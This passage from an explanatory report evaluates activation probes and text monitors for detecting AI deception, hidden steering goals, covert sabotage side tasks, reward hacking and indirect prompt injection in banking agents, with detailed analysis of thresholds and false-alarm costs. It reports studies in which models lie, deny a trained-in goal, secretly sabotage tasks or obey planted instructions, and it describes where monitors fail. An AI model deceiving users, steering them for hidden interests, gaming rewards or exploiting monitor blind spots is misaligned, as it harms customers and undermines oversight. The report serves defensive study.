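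The probe was then tested in quite different situations. In one, a model acting as a stock trader buys shares on a confidential tip and hides the reason from its manager. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

That 1% comes from chats unrelated to deception. The probe also flagged some honest replies in conversations where deception was a theme, which could be a problem for a bank whose customers ask about scams every day. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

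The same method did much worse on a smaller model and a wider range of lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets, some of them from the earlier study. The average AUROC was 0.689, and individual results ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the dataset with the lowest result, the probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

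One of the probe's mistakes is relevant to any assistant that speaks for a company with interests to protect, such as a bank's. The prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson, told it to protect the company's reputation, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers when the role calls for a lie.

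The team then wrote training instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure. Picking the best type for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. The best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. But it is hard for a bank to collect training examples that resemble the lies its own assistant might tell.

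A lie detector would still miss statements that are true but misleading. For example, "This fund has beaten inflation every year since 2023" may be accurate but omit a terrible decade before that. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), some probes presented as deception detectors are in effect trained as lie detectors.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept this limit and focus on detecting what they call a knowing falsehood. This includes a statement that contradicts a tool result earlier in the conversation, or the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds and trained several probes on them, including a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

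Researchers also found a way to use a lie-detection probe on an agent's actions. After each tool call, the software adds a question to the agent's context, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and fills in the answer "No". If the agent has just done something unauthorised, that answer is a lie. The software repeats this with the answer "Yes" and takes the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both.

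In the main test, each agent had an ordinary task, and in half of the runs it was also told to secretly carry out a harmful side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On Qwen3.5 397B, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor using Kimi K3.

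This is the best evidence so far that probes can outperform strong text monitors on agents, but the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, and the agents were following an instruction to misbehave, which may leave clearer traces than unprompted misbehavior. Three closed models also served as text monitors, but they did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The method also depends on the wording of the question. In a second set of longer tasks, a general question caused too many false alarms, so the team asked specifically about a hidden side task, but a bank would not always know what to ask about. High AUROCs can also mislead. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that misses most of agents' false reports at a strict threshold.

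### Steering the customer

Commercial steering is a realistic risk because someone can profit from it. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) cites reports of mental-health apps whose instructions made them promote drug sales without telling users this was advertising.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B to steer users who asked about AI chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, whenever its standing instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. The model also learned to deny having this goal. A text filter cannot distinguish such a denial from an honest one, because another model could give the same answer truthfully. An activation probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate.

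When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in this mode. Anyone auditing a model this way would have to question it under the conditions that trigger the steering, and a bank may not know what those conditions are.

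The experiment tested the probe only on denials of steering, so it does not show whether the probe would flag a biased recommendation, which is what would cost a customer money. A simpler method, which measures the probability that the model would admit to lying when asked, performed about as well. Its median AUROC across eight models with hidden goals was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. The GAVEL detectors described earlier did flag steering directly, though only in one synthetic test.

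### Instructions planted in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email, an invoice or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs probes for these injections on the tool outputs that its models read in many of its products.

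Kale and Vishwanath studied six open-weight models in AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. Probes trained in the usual way had AUROCs of 0.97 or higher. But a baseline that used seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, reached 0.96 to 0.98 without using the language model, at least in applications it had trained on. The attacks tended to arrive at predictable points and to make the tool output longer, so a probe could score well by recognising those signs.

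To expose the shortcut, the researchers replaced each attack with something harmless at the same point in the same task. They then retrained the probes with some of these harmless cases in the training data. The table shows the median share of cases that each version of the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications seen during training.

| Text the agent has just read | Usual training | With matched harmless cases |
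|---|---|---|
| The same tool output without the attack | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| The attack without its special formatting | 98% | 96% |

The third row matters to banks because their documents are full of instructions such as "Please return the signed form by Friday". Neither probe was trained on such instructions, and even the improved one flagged a third of them. In applications new to the probes, the improved probe raised fewer false alarms but caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the usual probe.

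The researchers also trained a simple word-counting classifier on the tool outputs. It separated attacks from their harmless counterparts at least as well as the probe, although it missed more of the unformatted attacks. Its threshold also transferred badly to new applications, where it caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe caught 82%. A bank that often connects its agents to new systems would have a reason to prefer the probe.

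These probes detect that the agent has read a planted instruction, but they don't predict whether it will obey. With the main attack format, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes that a model may represent the risk, or even describe it in words, and still make the unsafe call. It proposes responding to an alarm by inserting the opening of a reasoning passage for the agent to continue before it acts.

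### Reward hacking

An agent can also mislead its user because its training rewarded the appearance of success. Developers train models to score well on some measure, and a model may learn to raise the score without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. If a bank trained an assistant to close as many complaints as possible, the assistant might learn to mark complaints as resolved when they were not.

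*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor for reward hacking built on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary examples and another on examples of gaming a grading rule. They used sparse autoencoders to convert both versions' activations into features, then trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell the versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' scores over all tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5.

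They tested it on model versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The signal appeared early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so a monitor that read only the first few tokens could work on one model and fail on another.

The method's weakness is its training labels. Every token from the reward-hacking version of the model was labeled as reward hacking, even in answers that may have been good, so the classifier learned to tell which version was running. Its average score did rise with the share of bad training data, which makes the method more convincing as a check on a newly fine-tuned model than as an alarm for individual answers. Goodfire's *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues,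 2026) also looks for reward hacking, in coding tasks where a model can pass a test without solving the problem.

### The Barclays tool-call monitor

The agent study by Tatsat and Shater is the closest to a bank's needs. The two probes described earlier assess whether a tool is needed and how risky the next call is. These are more ordinary tasks than spotting agents that "might go rogue", which is how the headline of Mannix's article describes the system.

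The data came from recorded agent tasks published by Nvidia. For each step, the software rebuilds the text the agent had received up to that point, leaving out what it did next. The model processes this text, and the software averages the activations of the last 32 tokens at each of six layers in GPT-OSS 20B or four layers in Gemma 3 27B. A sparse autoencoder for each layer converts the average into features, which the software joins into one list. From this list, the tool-need probe uses 200 selected features for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma, while the risk probe uses 1,000 for each model. The label for tool need comes from the recorded next step, and the label for risk comes from the name of the tool.

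The table shows results on data held back from training. The detection and false-alarm rates follow from the counts in the paper.

| Measure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need: accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Steps needing a tool that the probe recognised | 760 of 1,027 (74%) | 691 of 927 (75%) |
| False alarms on steps needing no tool | 225 of 966 (23%) | 284 of 894 (32%) |
| Risk: accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
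| High-risk calls rated high | 49 of 69 (71%) | 61 of 89 (69%) |
| Other calls wrongly rated high | 20 of 918 (2%) | 30 of 915 (3%) |

The risk probe's result is weaker despite its higher accuracy. Of the 987 calls in the GPT-OSS test, 876 were low-risk, so a monitor that rated every call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time without flagging any risky calls. The probe's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher. It missed 20 of the 69 high-risk calls, and rated 17 of those 20 as low-risk. A bank that relied on it to block high-risk actions would have let more than a quarter of them through.

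The tool-need probe had a harder test, because about half of the steps needed a tool, and it clearly found a signal. In a replay where GPT-OSS chose its own actions, the model failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 258 of these 343 omissions. This is the probe's most useful result, because a filter that inspects finished calls would miss all of these omissions.

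But if an agent took 1,000 steps and half of them needed a tool, nearly half of the probe's warnings would be wrong. At the rates above, the agent would wrongly skip 171 calls, and the probe would flag about 129 of them. The agent would correctly make no call on about 460 other steps, and the probe would flag roughly 107 of those, assuming its usual false-positive rate applied. These false warnings may be acceptable if the only response is an extra database search. Tatsat and Shater did not test whether a language model reading the same conversation could find the omissions more accurately.

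### Transfer to a second benchmark

Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without retraining, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use. The tool-need probe agreed with the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. They call this the main transfer result, but the benchmark's make-up accounts for much of it. Gemma chose correctly on 99.8% of the steps that needed a tool, on 1.5% of those that did not, and on 87.6% overall. The share of steps that needed a tool, $p$, therefore satisfies

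$$0.998p + 0.015(1-p) = 0.876$$

which gives $p \approx 0.88$. GPT-OSS's error rates imply the same share. A rule that always answered "tool needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma one by ten percentage points. The probe may still have carried useful information on this benchmark, but the agreement figures do not show it.

The risk probe transferred poorly, matching the assigned risk level on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In a five-step stock-trading task, the probe correctly rated placing an order as high-risk, but gave the same rating to cancelling the order, opening a support ticket, and looking up the order's details and the account. Software that blocked high-risk calls would have blocked all five steps. Tatsat and Shater say the thresholds need resetting for new tools, and the risk levels were harder to match across the two sets of tools.

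### What the named features explain

Probes on raw activations did better on all the held-out measures. They raised tool-need accuracy to 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma, and risk accuracy to 94.0% and 96.3%. The raw risk probe for GPT-OSS correctly flagged 64 of 83 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 8 of the 881 others. On the Berkeley benchmark, the raw probes did better in three of the four comparisons.

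Tatsat and Shater accept this and defend the sparse autoencoder because it gives reviewers and auditors a list of named features. The Gemma list looks sensible, since the five features they present for the risk probe all concern passwords, logins or accounts. The GPT-OSS list also begins with passwords, but continues with "notable figures, formal declarations", "motivation / overcoming challenges", and "coordinates, measurements, data".

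A feature label such as "motivation / overcoming challenges" does little to help a reviewer explain why the software blocked a payment. The label may describe the feature poorly, or the feature may have accompanied risky calls in the training data by chance. The reviewer would have to study the feature separately to find out which. A list of such labels does not explain the alarm, though it might help a developer notice that a probe has learned something odd.

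The feature-removal test is inconclusive. Tatsat and Shater took ten steps for each model, set the highest-ranked features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed 4 of the 10 decisions and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average, and removing 20 also reversed four. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only one decision. Removing random features had almost no effect.

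This test shows that the GPT-OSS probe depends heavily on a few features. But the probe is a weighted sum, so removing large terms will usually change its output. The test removed the features only from the probe's input and did not involve the language model. Tatsat and Shater say that showing an effect on the agent's actions would require changing the features while the model is running.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a web-browsing agent that often tried to use buttons and search boxes that did not exist on the page. The sparse autoencoder features that best separated these errors from valid actions mostly had labels with no recognisable connection to the problem. Odd labels can be expected in other agent tasks too. Developers usually train sparse autoencoders on ordinary text, so the features may not include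 concepts that arise only when a model is acting, such as keeping to a plan.

### What a probe adds to a list of risky tools

The simplest alternative to the Barclays risk probe is a list of tool names. Tatsat and Shater used such a list to create their labels, matching keywords to sort 968 tools into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk. Reading data was low-risk, creating a file was medium-risk, and sending an email, changing a password or running a system command was high-risk.

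Once the agent has written its tool call, software can recover the label every time by looking up the tool's name. The probe predicts the result of that lookup a moment earlier, and for GPT-OSS it gets 29% of the high-risk cases wrong. The earlier prediction adds little if the software can hold the finished call until the lookup is done. Tatsat and Shater suggest that the password features show the probe responding to the consequences of an action and not just to tool names. However, several tools on the high-risk list handle passwords and logins, so the probe could have found these features by learning which topics go with which tools.

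The web-browsing errors are a similar case. A probe predicted them before the agent began to write, with an AUROC of 0.80, but did worse when Aghzal and colleagues changed only the formatting of the list of available actions. They defined an error as an action not on that list, so a few lines of code could catch every error once the agent had written it. The probe was more useful for correcting errors than for detecting them. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction fixed up to 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

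Paying the usual rent and sending £90,000 to a stranger may involve the same payment tool, so a list of tools is not enough to separate safe actions from risky ones. Ordinary rules about amounts and new payees can catch some risky payments. A probe might catch more, for example by detecting that the request to pay came from a planted instruction and not from the customer. The Barclays probe could not learn this distinction, because every call to a given tool carried the same label.

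A bank could test the idea by collecting pairs of payments that use the same tool for similar amounts, where the customer authorised only one. The list of tools couldn't be used to tell the two payments apart, so any correct distinction the probe made would add information. Kale and Vishwanath's matched cases follow the same principle, and their results suggest that a probe trained without such pairs would probably learn an easier distinction.

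## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

A monitor's threshold determines how many alarms reach a bank's staff and how many of those alarms are real. When breaches are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's assistant handles a million conversations a month, and 1 in 1,000 breaks company policy. The monitor detects 90% of those breaches, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

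| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches detected | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 64% |
| Review time per month | 1,815 hours | 233 hours |

The 9,990 false alarms are 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations. If a full-time reviewer works 150 hours a month, the bank needs about twelve reviewers at the looser threshold and fewer than two at the stricter one.

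The right-hand column uses a false-alarm rate close to the 0.05% of traffic on which Anthropic's monitor raises alarms. It overstates the monitor's performance, because the same probe would normally catch fewer breaches at a stricter threshold. If detection fell from 90% to 60%, the bank would get 600 real alarms (55% of all alarms) and miss 400 breaches instead of 100.

### Rare breaches and precision

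The share of alarms that are real is called precision. It depends on how common breaches are and on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate:

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{harmful cases}}{\text{harmless cases}} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

At the 1% threshold, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate is 90. With 999 harmless conversations for every breach, the bank gets about eleven false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 999, so a monitor that detects 90% of breaches would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%.

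*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors of prompt injections, applies the same arithmetic to a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. When 10% of inputs are attacks, 89% of the model's alarms are real. That share falls to 43% when 1% of inputs are attacks, and to 7% when 0.1% are. The model's ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate is about 75 in all three cases.

AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it does not show how many alarms will be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one when 2% of agent runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.936, and 24% of its alarms were real at the 2% attack rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks at a threshold meant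 to catch 80%.

Precision also depends on which harmless cases the monitor is run on. The first of those detectors had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. Because a bank's documents contain so many harmless instructions, a false-positive rate measured on general chat may be far below the rate the bank would get.

Published precision figures can therefore look better than a bank's would. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judges agents' actions detected 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The model's reported precision was 60%, but 8.1% of the test runs were rogue. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision below 2%.

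Before they start monitoring, few banks will know how often their assistant breaks policy. If the rate in the invented example were 1 in 10,000, precision would fall to about 1% at the looser threshold and 15% at the stricter one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates for this reason. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations involve large payments, and 200 of these break policy. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would raise 180 real alarms and 98 false ones, for a precision of 65%. The other 800 breaches would go unmonitored.

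### What alarms cost in transaction monitoring

No study in this field has measured what false alarms from an activation monitor cost a bank. The nearest comparison is the software banks use to look for money laundering in customers' transactions. It uses different data and helps banks meet a legal duty to report suspicious activity, but it shows what happens when employees must review large numbers of alerts.

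The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks' compliance costs in a 2020 report. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and reported nine to the authorities. Across the banks with detailed figures, monitoring and investigating alerts made up about 83% of the cost of reporting suspicious activity, while writing and filing the reports made up about 7%.

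Larger banks report a higher yield. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 of the trade group's members, counted about 16 million alerts and 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017, or one report for every 25 alerts. The two totals are not fully comparable, because the alert count covered only money laundering and some of the reports concerned fraud. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work.

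Estimates of the time per alert vary widely. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the US agency that receives the reports, allows 20 minutes to review a case and another 25 to document a decision not to report it. At those rates, the 1% threshold in the invented example would take about 7,800 hours a month, more than four times what ten-minute reviews would take. FinCEN's times apply to cases that have already passed an initial check, and many chats would need less. But Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says banks told the institute that they spend 21.41 hours on each report they file, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The gap may be partly because FinCEN left out the first review of alerts, for which it had no data. A bank should time its own reviewers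 before setting a threshold.

Spending on AI has not yet solved the problem of false positives. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey in which 52% of firms called false positives a highly significant problem in their surveillance, with no meaningful improvement since 2024. A company that sells surveillance software commissioned the survey.

A better classifier can still help a great deal. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week from transaction and account records, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The bank uses a threshold of 0.8, which gave the best F1 score in tests. That threshold missed about one known mule in five in the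 tests, but the team accepted this because a lower one would have produced more alerts than the analysts could handle. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts, compared with 61% for the bank's older rules.

### A rule based on costs

Staff capacity limits how many alarms a bank can review, but it does not show whether the bank has hired too many reviewers or too few. To judge that, the bank has to compare the cost of an alarm with the harm it prevents.

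Let $M$ be the cost of a missed breach that an alarm would have prevented, $R$ the cost of a review, and $B$ the cost of wrongly blocking or delaying a customer. Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation with a given score is a breach. An alarm always costs $R$, and it costs $B$ as well if the conversation is harmless. Staying silent costs $M$ if the conversation is a breach. The alarm is worth raising when

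$$pM > R + (1-p)B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{R+B}{M+B}$$

With invented costs of £500 for a miss, £5 for a review and £15 for a wrongly blocked customer, the right-hand side is 20/515, or 3.9%. The bank should set its threshold at the score where about 1 in 26 conversations is a breach.

This probability applies to conversations right at the threshold, not to the average over all alarms. Suppose the same probe detects 60% of breaches at the 0.05% false-positive rate. Loosening the threshold to the 1% rate adds 300 real alarms and about 9,490 false ones. Only 3.1% of these extra alarms are real, which is below 3.9%, so they cost more than they save, even though 8% of all alarms at the 1% rate are real. The monthly cost of misses, reviews and wrongly blocked customers is about £213,000 at the stricter threshold, £254,000 at the looser one and £500,000 without a monitor.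 The looser threshold would be cheaper than the stricter one if a miss cost more than about £640.

The required probability also depends on what the software does after an alarm. If it only queues the conversation for review and lets the customer carry on, $B$ is zero and the required probability falls to 1%, although a review that comes after a payment may prevent little of the harm. A bank could also use two thresholds on one probe, a low one for review and a high one for blocking. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar point about phone fraud, where more false alarms may be acceptable when the response is to call a customer back before a large transfer than when it is to cut off routine calls.

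A probe's raw score is a poor substitute for $p$. Suppose the training set was half harmful and half harmless, and that within it, 90% of texts scoring 0.9 were harmful. In traffic where 1 conversation in 1,000 is a breach, the same score means a probability of about 0.9%:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

OCBC adjusts its scores with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to held-out cases so that a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 80%. A bank would need to fit the curve to cases that reflect its real traffic.

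The cost of wrongly blocking a customer is probably the hardest to estimate. *TWGuard* (2026), which tunes a text guardrail to a local language setting, reports from field use that false positives can substantially worsen customers' experience and raise maintenance costs, but it gives no monetary estimate for either effect.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

The cost rule works only if a bank can predict a monitor's detection and false-positive rates at the threshold it chooses. Gao tested this in four settings. In each, Gao used a calibration set of harmless cases to choose two thresholds, one to keep the false-positive rate below 5% and the other to keep it below 10%, each with 95% confidence. Gao then applied both thresholds unchanged to new cases.

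The settings differ in what the monitor has to predict:

- whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues
- whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, judged before it starts to reply
- whether an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output, in the AgentDojo environment
- whether a browser agent working in customer-management software will fail its task, in ST-WebAgentBench

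Gao compared monitors that used text, activations or both. For refusals and the two agent settings, the text monitor included forecasts from a larger language model, Qwen 14B. The table gives results on the new cases.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | Detected at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
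| High stakes: both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals: text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusals: both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo: text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo: activations, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo: both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo: activations, mean of tokens | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

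Activations clearly helped in the high-stakes and refusal tasks. At the 5% setting, adding them to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes messages by 26 percentage points. The combined monitor still missed more than a third of those messages, despite an AUROC of 0.957. No monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao had required at both settings, though another operator might accept less.

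In the starkest case, the AgentDojo monitor that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting. An extreme hypothetical shows how this can happen. Suppose 8% of safe attempts score above every unsafe attempt and the other 92% score below them all. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of safe attempts is higher than every unsafe attempt's score, so the monitor detects no unsafe attempts.

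The monitor's AUROC and detection rate are also calculated differently. The agent tried each case ten times, and the AUROC compares individual attempts. For the alarm rates, Gao used the highest score among a case's safe attempts and the highest among its unsafe ones, so a single high-scoring safe attempt could raise the threshold.

At their 10% setting, the other AgentDojo monitors erred in the opposite direction, raising false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since the activation monitor would have had about a 1 in 570 chance of raising so many if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The two sets contained different user tasks, which was apparently enough to make the threshold inaccurate even though the agent, the attack and the software stayed the same. The text monitor had the same problem, so switching from activations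 to text would not have avoided it.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. These were too few to support even the 10% setting, so the software set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting the lack of alarms as a false-positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

AgentDojo's results come from one attack, one layer of one small model, and 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than Gao had planned for. They also depend on the number of attempts. The text monitor detected 5% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting with all ten attempts, but 36% with only the first attempt at each case, when just 14 cases were unsafe. The audit therefore does not show that activation monitors usually fail, but it does show that neither AUROC nor a threshold's intended false-positive rate reliably predicts what will happen on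 new tasks.

Builders can train a monitor for strict thresholds. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% detected only 57% of refusals, compared with 72% for the original monitor.

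Many published results are more favourable than Gao's because the researchers choose the threshold using the same data they test on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, does this for its 1% false-positive results and acknowledges that it favours the detectors, since a company would have to choose the threshold in advance.

### False alarms over a whole task

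An agent gives its monitor a chance to raise a false alarm at every step, but the customer cares about the whole task. If each of $n$ harmless steps has a probability $q$ of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability that none does is $(1-q)^n$. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate at each step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. A bank that blocked a task at the first alarm would stop about two in five harmless ten-step tasks.

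The Barclays risk probe on GPT-OSS wrongly rated about 2% of calls as high-risk. If those errors were independent, a task with ten calls would have about a 20% chance of at least one needless block.

Steps in the same task are seldom independent, so the false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of steps and each task has ten steps. If a single odd document sets off the monitor at every step, the false alarms cluster in a few tasks, and the rate per task may be as low as 5%. If no task contains more than one false alarm, the rate per task is 50%. A bank therefore has to measure false alarms per task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* does this by reporting the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged tool output.

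### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The simplest way to set a strict threshold is to score a set of harmless cases and raise alarms only above the highest score. Whether this is safe depends on the number of cases.

The reasoning that gave about 300 harmless texts for the loan-text flag works for any maximum false-positive rate $\alpha$. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ independent calibration cases happened to fall below the score that a share $\alpha$ of harmless traffic exceeds. For 95% confidence, the chance of this must be at most 0.05:

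$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Maximum false-positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The number of calibration cases needed is roughly three divided by the target false-alarm rate. This is a minimum, and a threshold set with so few cases may be so high that it catches few breaches. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 100 calibration cases in AgentDojo, Gao's method could allow one case to score above the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and four above the threshold for a 10% rate. With 372 cases for refusals, it could allow 11 and 27.

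The requirement that cases be independent is hard to meet, because ten turns of one conversation, or ten versions of one test prompt, may count for little more than a single case. For an agent, the bank can take the highest score from each harmless task and treat the task as one case. Then 299 tasks are enough to certify a 1% rate per task, even if errors cluster within tasks. If the bank counted single steps instead, it would need a rate of about 0.1% per step to reach 1% over ten independent steps, and certifying that rate would take about 3,000 independent steps.

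Real traffic also contains breaches. A random sample of 3,000 conversations in the invented example would include about three, and if one of those breaches had the highest score, the threshold would be too high. Reviewers can prevent this without reading the whole sample by reading down from the highest-scoring conversation, setting aside real breaches, until they reach the harmless one that sets the threshold.

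Certifying the detection rate requires harmful cases, which are much scarcer than benign ones. The Gao monitor that detected 20 of 38 unsafe cases had a measured rate of 53%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 69%. Even a large calibration set supports a threshold only for similar traffic, as the AgentDojo results show. A model update can also change the scores.

### Uneven false alarms

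A monitor with an acceptable overall false-positive rate can still flag some customers far more often than others. Suppose 90% of a bank's harmless conversations are in English, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 10% are in Polish, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, but a harmless conversation in Polish is eleven times as likely to be flagged as one in English, and Polish conversations produce 55% of all false alarms. The "living room" feature that failed on French text also shows that a detector can behave differently in another language, although it missed cases rather than raising false alarms.

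The AgentDojo test showed such clustering on a small scale. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the Slack messaging application. The Slack figure is based on only two false alarms, so it isn't a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to collect more cases. Every correct detection at that setting was also in Slack, so the monitors gave no protection in the other applications.

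OCBC's system flagged older customers more often, and a customer's age was its most influential input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. They left gender and ethnicity out of the model, but warn that age and location can still lead to indirect discrimination. They do not report false-positive rates by age, so it is unclear whether older customers also faced more false alarms. An activation monitor could have the same problem even without a customer's age or location as inputs, because the customer's spelling, dialect or choice of words affects the activations.

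A bank can instead require the false-positive rate to stay below its limit in every group. Gao describes this option but lacked the data to test it. The bank would need a calibration sample for each group. Certifying a 1% rate takes 299 harmless cases for one language and 2,990 for ten. To be 95% confident that all ten languages meet the limit, the bank would need about 528 cases in each, because every additional check adds another chance of error.

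Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise false alarm rates, but it can also reduce detection. If the probe separates harmful from harmless Polish messages poorly, raising the Polish threshold will reduce false alarms for Polish speakers but miss more of the breaches in their conversations. Training the probe on more Polish examples could improve both rates. Better training data is also the better remedy for differences by age or ethnicity, since a bank may not know which group a customer belongs to, and setting a threshold for each group would mean treating customers differently because of their age or ethnicity.

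## Running monitors on live traffic: delay, computing cost and escalation

A probe has to compute its score while a customer waits, but the calculation is very small. Most of the delay comes from getting activations out of a busy server, and most of the running cost comes from the second check that a suspicious score triggers.

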